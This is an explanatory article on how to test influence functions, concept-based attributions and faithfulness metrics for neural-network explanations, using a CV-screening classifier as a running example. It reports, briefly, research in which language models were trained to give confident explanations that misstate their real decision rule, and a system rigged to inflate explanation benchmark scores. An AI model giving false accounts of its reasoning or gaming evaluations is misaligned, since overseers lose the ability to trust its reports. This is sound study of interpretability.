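# Checking explanations of neural networks: when to trust influence functions and concept-based attributions

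## What the two kinds of explanation claim

Influence functions and concept-based attributions are two families of methods for explaining why a neural network produced a particular output. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so reading its code does not reveal why it produced that output. Influence functions trace the output back to the examples the network learned from. Concept-based attributions trace it to an idea that a person would recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or work experience in a CV.

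Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), introduced a concept-based method that became widely used. Engineers use such methods to find faulty training data or an unwanted bias. Neither method guarantees a correct answer, so the results need checking.

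### A rejected job application

Suppose an employer uses a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, to label job applications "not recommended", "potential hire" or "recommended". *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of artificial CVs with these three labels. One describes a 41-year-old woman with nine years in digital marketing, a high-school education and a low socioeconomic background. Suppose the classifier rejects her.

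Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that Amazon had been building such a system since 2014, to rate applicants from one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the tool had learned from ten years of submitted CVs, most of them from men, and did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. An engineer examining the tool would want to know which old CVs had shaped its ratings and whether gender was affecting those ratings.

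The employer in the running example starts with training examples, which are past applications, each paired with a recruiter's verdict. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which stay the same from one applicant to the next. A CV enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations, and they differ with every CV. The last layer produces a score for each verdict.

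Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer on an example is from the right one. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. Training software repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, researchers can use gradients to estimate the effect of a small change without making it, and both kinds of explanation rely on such estimates.

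Retraining means running the whole training procedure again, usually on an altered set of examples. The result depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes chance choices such as the starting values of the parameters and the way the software groups examples into batches. Training on the same data can therefore yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. An applicant close to the borderline might fail under one seed and pass under another, even though the past applications are the same.

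### Two forecasts that can fail

An influence function explains the rejection by giving every past application a score. The rejection is the query, the output whose causes in the training data someone wants to find. A high score is a claim that the application pushed the decision towards rejection. Koh and Liang pose this as a counterfactual question, asking how the prediction would differ if the model had never had a given training example. So if someone deletes the high-scoring applications and retrains the model, its score for "not recommended" should drop by roughly the predicted amount. The explanation was wrong if the new model rejects the applicant just as firmly.

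The leave-one-out effect is the change caused by deleting a single training example. Measuring it for every example would take one retraining per example, so influence functions estimate it from gradients, by calculating roughly what would happen if the example counted slightly more or less. The estimated effect is often tiny. Even the past application with the highest score can have too little effect for its removal to reverse the model's decision.

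Influence is also different from resemblance. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression, a classifier much simpler than a neural network, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that one training image of a 7 lowered the classifier's estimated probability that another 7 was a 7. Similarly, a past rejection could count in the marketing applicant's favour. Some tools only retrieve similar examples. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present a system that finds the training text most similar to an output by the model's own internal measure, and they say explicitly that this is not a claim of causal influence. A user who concludes from such a list that the documents caused the output is drawing a conclusion that the list doesn't support.

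A concept-based attribution assigns scores to concepts, such as work experience, rather than to past applications. A high score is a claim that the concept affected the decision. If the claim is right, changing the work experience in the CV and rerunning the same classifier, without retraining it, should change the classifier's scores.

Toker and colleagues make this kind of change on a large scale. They had the language model GPT-4o write each CV from a list of attributes (race, gender, age, education, socioeconomic status, work experience and others), then rewrite it with one attribute changed and the same narrative outline. In the marketing applicant's second CV, her socioeconomic status rises from low to medium. The pair also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The second CV has a line about leading teams that the first lacks, so a better rating would not be due to her socioeconomic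 status alone.

Over many such pairs, work experience had the largest effect on GPT-4o's ratings of the CVs, followed by education and race. Two of the explanation methods compared ranked education first and left race out of their top three. Either ranking would have looked sensible to a recruiter.

The two explanations of the rejection can both be true. The classifier may have marked the applicant down for her experience, and it may have learned to do so because recruiters turned down similar people years ago. According to Koh and Liang, most earlier methods explained a prediction in terms of a fixed model, whereas influence functions address where the model came from.

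### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A network turns each CV into a long list of activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The activations aren't labelled with concepts such as "work experience". A concept vector is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent one of these concepts.

Kim and colleagues find the direction from examples. For work experience, an analyst would gather CVs that show plenty of it and a second, random set, run both through the network and record the activations at one layer. The analyst would then train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the side with the concept. In some of their experiments with images, about 30 pictures were enough to define a concept. They test whether stripes matter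 to the classification "zebra" by computing whether a small step along the stripes direction would raise the zebra score.

The vector captures whatever sets the chosen examples apart, which may include more than the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. If the experienced applicants in the example set are also older, the "experience" vector will partly represent age.

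A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. "Sparse" means that only a few directions are active at a time. People then name a direction by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary of 16,384 directions for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. In their tests, the rebuilt activations had an average similarity of 0.89 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means that they point the same way, so an explanation based on the dictionary leaves something out.

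### Present, used, learned from

People tend to confuse three questions about work experience: whether the activations contain information about it, whether the classifier uses that information in its decisions, and which training examples it learned to do so from.

The usual tool for detecting whether information is present in a network's activations is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. If a probe can predict how long an applicant has worked from one layer's activations, that layer contains the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, warns that early work largely assumed the model relies on what the probe finds.

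A toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a network can contain information it doesn't use. The network adds three numbers. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, its three internal units hold 5 (the sum of the first two numbers), 9 (the sum of all three) and 4 (the last number). The output copies the second unit and gives the other two no weight. A probe on the first unit therefore recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but overwriting that unit with any value would leave the output at 9.

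Trained networks show the same gap. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words. A probe on its final activations was 85% accurate at identifying where a phrase begins, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When the researchers erased that information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a certain type of noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94% to 12%. The drop to 12% somewhat overstates how much BERT relies on this information, since erasing the same number of random directions already lowered accuracy to 56%. The phrase result applies only from that point in the network onwards, and the researchers suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

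More recently, Tiwari and colleagues found the gap inside a single probe. They split a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder directions. Of the 100 directions that contributed most to the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Removing directions from the overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing directions that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. The 27% is the best case. On statements not used to choose the directions, removing overlapping directions flipped 12% of the answers and removing probe-only directions flipped 9%.

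How much a model uses a concept also varies from input to input. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) pushed the activations of four language models along concept directions for 50 concepts. The same direction could promote its concept in one text and suppress it in another, and it had little effect where the surrounding text made words for that concept improbable. Similarly, a hiring classifier might rely on work experience when it rates a would-be manager and barely use it when it rates an apprentice. The question of whether a model uses a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

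A concept score also doesn't show where the model learned something. To find out, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, train one language model on a full body of text and another on the same text without any sentences that have a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model masters the construction, the removed sentences are what taught it. They also warn that an example may have a high influence score because it shares some other feature with the query, one that tends to occur alongside the property of interest. For instance, the past applications that pushed hardest towards the rejection might all show short careers, but have scored highly because they, like the rejected one, came from marketing. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned about experience from them.

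### What there is to check against

Explanations of an ordinary trained model are difficult to check because the right explanation isn't available for comparison. Engineers choose the training examples, the loss and the arrangement of layers, but a huge number of small automatic adjustments set the parameters, and no one writes a line of code such as "reject anyone with under ten years' experience". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own Claude models develop strategies during training that are inscrutable to their developers.

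Observing a model's behaviour is not enough to establish how it works internally. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) stresses that two models can behave identically through very different internal processes. For example, one hiring classifier could rely on years of experience and another on age. If older applicants had longer careers, the two would agree on nearly every CV, but they would disagree about a 50-year-old who had just changed profession.

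Asking the model to explain its own decisions is no safer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide by one rule and to explain their decisions by another that shared no factors with it. The models confidently gave the false explanation.

Researchers therefore check explanations against a reference, an independent result that bears on the same claim. One reference is retraining. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) removed the training examples that their scores identified as causes of a model's bad behaviour, trained the model again and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Another is intervention, in which researchers change a concept in the input, or a direction in the activations, and record how the finished model's behaviour changes. The most exact reference is a planted rule, which researchers already know and build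 the model around. They can train the model to follow the rule, as Zhong and colleagues did, or compile a small program directly into the parameters, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes. Human judgement, which Kim and colleagues used in experiments with volunteers, shows what people take away from an explanation, but people can be convinced by an explanation that is not faithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model does.

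## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests must distinguish between the two properties. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

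Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate an explanation measures only its plausibility, since anyone who could recognise the faithful explanation would already understand the model. They also reject scoring explanations against human-provided answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining too, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may look wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. That requires a scale, and researchers have proposed many that give conflicting results.

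### Three choices behind every test

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the disagreement to three choices the tester makes: which comparisons to make, usually between the original input and altered versions of it; which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour; and how to combine the responses into one number. The paper rewrites eight published criteria in terms of these choices.

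Their framework covers explanations in terms of an input's features, such as the words of a CV. A feature attribution gives every word a score, while a rationale is a selection of a few important words. In the formulas below, s is the model's score for the output being explained.

Two common criteria for rationales come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for models that process text:

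sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(named words alone)

comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without the named words)

Lower sufficiency is better, because it means that the named words alone preserve most of the score. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because it means that the score falls when those words go. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.)

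Suppose a classifier scores a CV for "recommended" by adding 0.6 if it contains "managed" or "supervised" and 0.4 if it contains "degree". A CV with all three words scores 1.0. One explanation of this score names "managed" and another names "degree".

| Named word | Score with only that word | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
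| "managed" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "degree" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"Managed" does better on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score by itself, but worse on comprehensiveness because "supervised" compensates when it is removed. Both calculations are correct, but they favor different words in this CV because naming a word can mean either that it is enough to produce most of the score or that the score depends on it.

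Infidelity is a criterion for feature attributions, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It measures how badly the attribution predicts the effect of changing the input:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, I is a change to it, and φ is the list of attribution scores. φ · I is the attribution's predicted drop in the model's score, and the square bracket holds the actual drop. If each word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the predicted drop is the sum of the deleted words' attribution scores. Lower infidelity is better.

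An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes the tester averages over. Suppose one attribution gives "managed", "supervised" and "degree" the scores 0, 0 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the tester deletes one word at a time, the first attribution predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the second has an infidelity of 0.06. If the tester instead deletes "managed" and "supervised" together, the second predicts the drop exactly and the first has an infidelity of 0.36.

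Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the tester's choice of changes to the input largely determines which explanation scores best. Very small changes to one feature at a time make the gradient the best possible explanation. Removing whole features one at a time favours occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature alone is removed. Removing groups of features, with a particular weighting, favours the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

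Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the faithfulness metrics sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with only four features, whose score never falls when a feature is added. They argue that better measurement cannot remove such conflicts. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A list of words or scores alone doesn't make one, so how people use the explanation has to determine what it claims.

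Researchers can also test the criteria themselves. Chan and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), measure how often a criterion ranks the more faithful of two explanations first. They need pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known, so they pair explanations from real methods with random ones. This test can identify a criterion that fails to detect useless explanations, but it can't show whether "managed" or "degree" is the more faithful explanation.

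### What feature attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from methods that are both complete and linear cannot be used to answer certain questions reliably. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline, which may be a blank input or the training data. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

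The theorems concern what happens when one feature changes within some range of its present value, for example whether an extra year of experience would help an applicant. Consider any rule that answers such a question from the attribution scores alone. Its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. The main theorem is:

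specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with both at 0.5.

An attribution score that satisfies completeness may not show how the output would change if the feature increased. For example, suppose a classifier scores applicants only on years of experience. For an applicant with nine years and a baseline of zero, completeness requires the attribution score to equal the output at nine years minus the output at zero. If the output rises for five years and then stays flat, the score is positive, although a tenth year would add nothing. If the output instead dips, returns to its starting level at year nine and keeps rising, the score is zero, although a tenth year would increase the output.

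The proof extends this idea to show that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. It requires a baseline at least partly outside the region near the input, and a class of models flexible enough to vary freely outside that region, as neural networks are.

Real networks may be easier to explain than the worst case covered by a theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

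The theorems in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) apply only to complete and linear methods, although the paper describes the result as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems don't apply if the model is linear, and the gradient remains reliable for sufficiently small changes. An engineer can also skip attribution and query the model directly. In one example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

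*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one by one can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scoring whole groups avoids that failure.

These theorems don't cover influence functions, because those score training examples, or concept scores that use only gradients. A gradient can still mislead about the effect of a large change in a concept, though.

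### Inputs unlike anything in training

To compute sufficiency for "managed", a tester gives the classifier a CV containing only that word. The training data contained nothing like it, so the input is out-of-distribution. A common worry is that the score may drop because the input is strange rather than because it lacks information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this worry misplaces the problem. For a given trained model, they say, the deletion clearly did cause the drop. But because the model was never trained on such inputs, its response depends partly on the random seed and other chance factors that people don't expect an explanation to include. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its answers by replacing each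 word with a placeholder symbol. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which never appeared in the training data.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues pair every training example with a copy that lacks most of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. It also lowered comprehensiveness, by up to 24 points for explanations found by random search, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores. Only people who can train the model can use this remedy, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed may still have some effect.

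Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how easily someone could exploit the problem. They gave a film-review classifier a detector for reviews with missing words. The system handled complete reviews as before, but for incomplete ones it returned whatever confidence would improve the test result. One method's comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, even though its explanations and the classifier's predictions on the original reviews stayed the same. With the detector, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it.

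The problem extends beyond text. In *GInX-Eval* (2023), explanation methods picked out fragments to explain why a molecule was toxic, but the model treated those fragments more like non-toxic molecules. Toker and colleagues' rewritten CVs avoid much of this problem because each one is still a complete CV.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues use an example from US lending law to show how an explanation's purpose can narrow the three choices. A lender that refuses someone credit must state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which imposes this duty, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the regulation in 2026, but this requirement still applies.

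Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select the reasons. Their procedure compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference applicant affects the answer. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval line, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and show her where she fell short. One of the regulator's examples also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

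Factors that act together are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score when both are present, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons given. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

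Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues give no rule for handling such combinations, but their framework makes the choice explicit and shows what a lender would have to justify.

### The case against faithfulness as a goal

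*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) examines the conflict between criteria in graph neural networks, which process sets of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Changing which alterations a test allowed also changed how three networks ranked for the sufficiency of their explanations. Some popular criteria couldn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant links, because they delete the entire explanation at once and the result is the same with or without those links.

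Azzolin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is "not always a sensible design goal" and support this with a proof. A perfectly faithful explanation must include everything that could alter the output. In an injective network, which never maps different inputs to the same internal result, that means everything within the network's reach, so the explanation gives the user no information. The proof doesn't apply to modular networks, which select part of the input and classify the input using only that part.

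This is a strong argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg had already called a "unicorn". It is weaker against a graded measure, which can still distinguish parts that matter a lot from parts that barely matter. Azzolin and colleagues also warn that a bank could pick favorable test settings and keep them secret. Publishing the three choices would at least let outsiders challenge them.

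### Influence and concept scores in the same form

According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), most definitions of faithfulness for explanations that score features or cite examples involve changing the input and observing the output. This suits concept scores, but an influence score describes the effect of changing the training data. Shanklin and colleagues limit their framework to a fixed model and exclude tests that retrain it. The same three choices arise when comparing two trained models.

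| Choice | Influence score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A model trained on all the examples, and one trained without a given example or with slightly less weight on it | One trained model, before and after a change to the concept in the input or a small step along the concept vector |
| Response in the explanation's favour | The output for the query changes by the predicted amount | The output for the class changes in the predicted direction, and by the predicted amount if the score gives one |
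| Combination | An average over random seeds, then a correlation between predicted and actual changes over many examples or subsets | The average change over inputs, or the share of inputs for which the output rises |

In TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method, the score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class output. The causal concept effect is the average change in the output when someone changes the concept in the input. Even when computed from the same changes, the two measures can suggest opposite effects. Suppose more work experience raises the score for "recommended" by 0.01 on 90 CVs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 10. The share is 90%, which suggests that experience helps, but the average change is −0.041.

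How random seeds are handled matters just as much for influence scores. Removing one past application from the training data may change the marketing applicant's score less than changing the seed does. A tester who compares only one run with the application and one without it could then mistake random variation for the application's influence, or miss an influence that averaging over many runs would reveal.

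## How influence functions are computed and what they estimate

To estimate the effect of deleting a training example, the influence calculation starts from the weight that the example carries in training. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, J(θ), in which every example has weight 1/n. Koh and Liang add a small extra weight ε to one example, z, and look for the parameters that minimise

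J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's weight, which has the same effect as deleting it. The best parameters now depend on ε, so we can write them as θ(ε). The derivation finds how fast θ(ε) moves as ε leaves zero, then assumes that it keeps moving at that rate all the way to −1/n.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this means that for every small ε

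∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Raising ε slightly from zero adds a little of z's gradient to the left-hand side. It also moves the parameters, which changes ∇J. The sum stays at zero only if these two changes cancel:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

The last step is the chain rule. If f is the model's output for the query, its rate of change with ε is its rate of change with the parameters times the parameters' rate of change with ε:

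influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted effect of deleting z. In the hiring example, f is the classifier's score for "not recommended" and z is one past application.

The gradient of the loss on z measures how strongly the example pushes each parameter, but the rest of the training data limits how far the parameter moves. Suppose z pushes two parameters equally, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along one and 0.1 along the other. The inverse Hessian divides each push by the curvature, so the second parameter moves 100 times as far as the first. In Koh and Liang's test with handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian makes every training image of a 7 appear helpful for recognising another 7, even the harmful ones.

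### Removing one number from an average

The mean of 0, 2, 4 and 10 is 4. We can treat it as a trained model with a single parameter, because the mean is the value of θ that minimises the average of (θ − x)²/2. With this loss, the gradient for an example x is θ − x and the Hessian is 1.

At θ = 4 the gradient for the example 10 is −6, so dθ/dε is 6. Deleting the 10 means setting ε to −1/4, which gives an estimated shift of −1.5. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the real shift is −2.

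The estimate falls short because the formula accounts for losing the 10's pull but not its contribution to the curvature. The other three numbers have only three quarters of the original curvature, and dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct shift of −2. For n numbers, the estimated shift is (n − 1)/n of the real one, so the gap shrinks as the data grow, from 25% of the real shift for four numbers to 0.1% for a thousand.

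Applying the chain rule adds another error. If the query is the loss on a new number, 8, the formula predicts that deleting the 10 raises this loss by 6, but the loss actually rises by 10, from 8 to 18. With more data, the parameter would move less, so this straight-line approximation would also be more accurate.

Deleting many examples at once makes the estimate too small again, even in a large dataset. If k of n numbers are deleted, the estimated shift in the mean is only (n − k)/n of the real shift, or half of it when half the data is deleted. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that, across a range of datasets, the estimated effects of deleting groups correlated highly with the real effects but were consistently too small. The paper also proves that this pattern need not hold in general, and leaves open whether it extends to neural networks.

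The example also shows why statisticians first wanted influence functions. A number's influence on the mean is its distance from the mean, which has no upper limit. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, an estimate with an unbounded influence function is sensitive to extreme observations.

### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction around it, that training has reached this minimum, and that the change in the training example's weight is small enough for a straight-line approximation. Logistic regression with L2 regularisation (weight decay), which penalises large parameters, has a loss with this shape.

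The original influence function formula divides by the curvature of the loss and assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained parameters. Neural networks usually don't meet this assumption. They often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data equally well and the loss is flat in some directions, where the formula would divide by zero. Engineers also tend to stop training early, to save computing time or to keep the network from fitting noise, which can leave directions in which the loss curves downwards. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the original formula as undefined under these conditions.

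The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.001 is treated as having curvature 0.101, so the estimated movement along it shrinks about a hundredfold. The estimated movement along a direction with curvature 10 hardly changes. Damping stabilizes the calculation by suppressing movement in flat directions, where the original formula predicts the largest effects.

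A small amount of damping may not be enough. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report that the most negative curvature in their image classifier was about −5, while the regularisation they used was around 0.0001. Researchers now often replace the Hessian as well, with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G. This matrix treats the network's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters, and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For common losses that curvature is never negative, so G plus damping always has an inverse. The practical formula is

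influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

### Cheaper versions of the curvature

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Software avoids building the matrix by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient once, then comparing the result with each training example's gradient. The main methods differ in how much of the curvature they keep.

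| Method | What it keeps of the curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing: every direction counts as equally curved | One gradient per training example |
| LiSSA | All of G or H in principle, estimated from random batches | Often thousands of steps for every query, each at least as expensive as a gradient |
| K-FAC | A simplified curvature within each layer, and nothing between layers | Two smaller matrices per layer, which the software inverts once per model |
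| EK-FAC | The same directions as K-FAC, with the curvature along each one measured separately | More memory, about three times that of the weights if a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs |

Gradient similarity takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, and leaves out the Hessian. The variant TracIn sums these products over several saved checkpoints. Schioppa and colleagues object that TracIn treats the contributions of training steps as separate, although a change at one step alters every later step.

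A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that block with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's input activations vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. This approximation assumes that the activations and those gradients are independent. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the network's actual gradients, which corrects part of the error.

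*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applies EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The analysis includes only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treats the attention layers as fixed.

Once the curvature was handled, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing this for all the training text would have taken as much computation as the original training, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues sometimes shortlisted 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, but this can miss passages related to it only in meaning. At other times, they compressed the gradients of many queries, kept them in memory and compared them all with each training gradient in a single pass through the text.

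Another solution is to store the training gradients for later queries, but a full gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes per example. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses EK-FAC to choose which directions to keep, then stores only the sign of the gradient along each, plus a few scale factors. In tests on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this method predicted the results of retraining better than other compression methods that used 16 times the storage.

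### The fragility debate

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the effects of deleting training examples and retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes after retraining. The estimates also tracked the changes after retraining in a small neural network, though that retraining started from the already trained parameters.

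Later tests were less encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) began with an iris-flower classifier small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

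Basu and colleagues also trained a network with weight decay on handwritten digits. The estimates were good for the training images with the highest influence scores but much worse for images with low scores. A test that covers only the highest-scoring images can therefore make a method look more accurate than it is across the training set.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied that the validation procedure might be at fault. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also questioned the practice of retraining from the finished model. During retraining, the loss on the test example settled smoothly in the iris network but jumped sharply in a network trained on handwritten digits, which suggested that the digit network had left its original minimum.

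They also criticize rank correlation, showing two cases where it is about 0.85. The estimated and real changes follow each other closely in one case but differ widely in the other. This is a fair objection if someone wants to know how large an effect is, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants a shortlist of past applications to inspect.

The reply leaves the accuracy of the estimates in doubt. Epifano and colleagues calculated influence for the last layer only, so their experiment does not exactly repeat the earlier one. In their own tests on larger image datasets, the estimates became much less accurate as the networks grew. They acknowledge that they could not determine where or why the validation procedure fails.

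### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) diagnoses the gap between full retraining and the influence estimate more precisely. It moves from one to the other in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measures how much each step changes the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the results for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing and for a two-layer language model. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

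| Difference | What changes at this step | Clothing classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original starting values | 2.97 | 57.9 |
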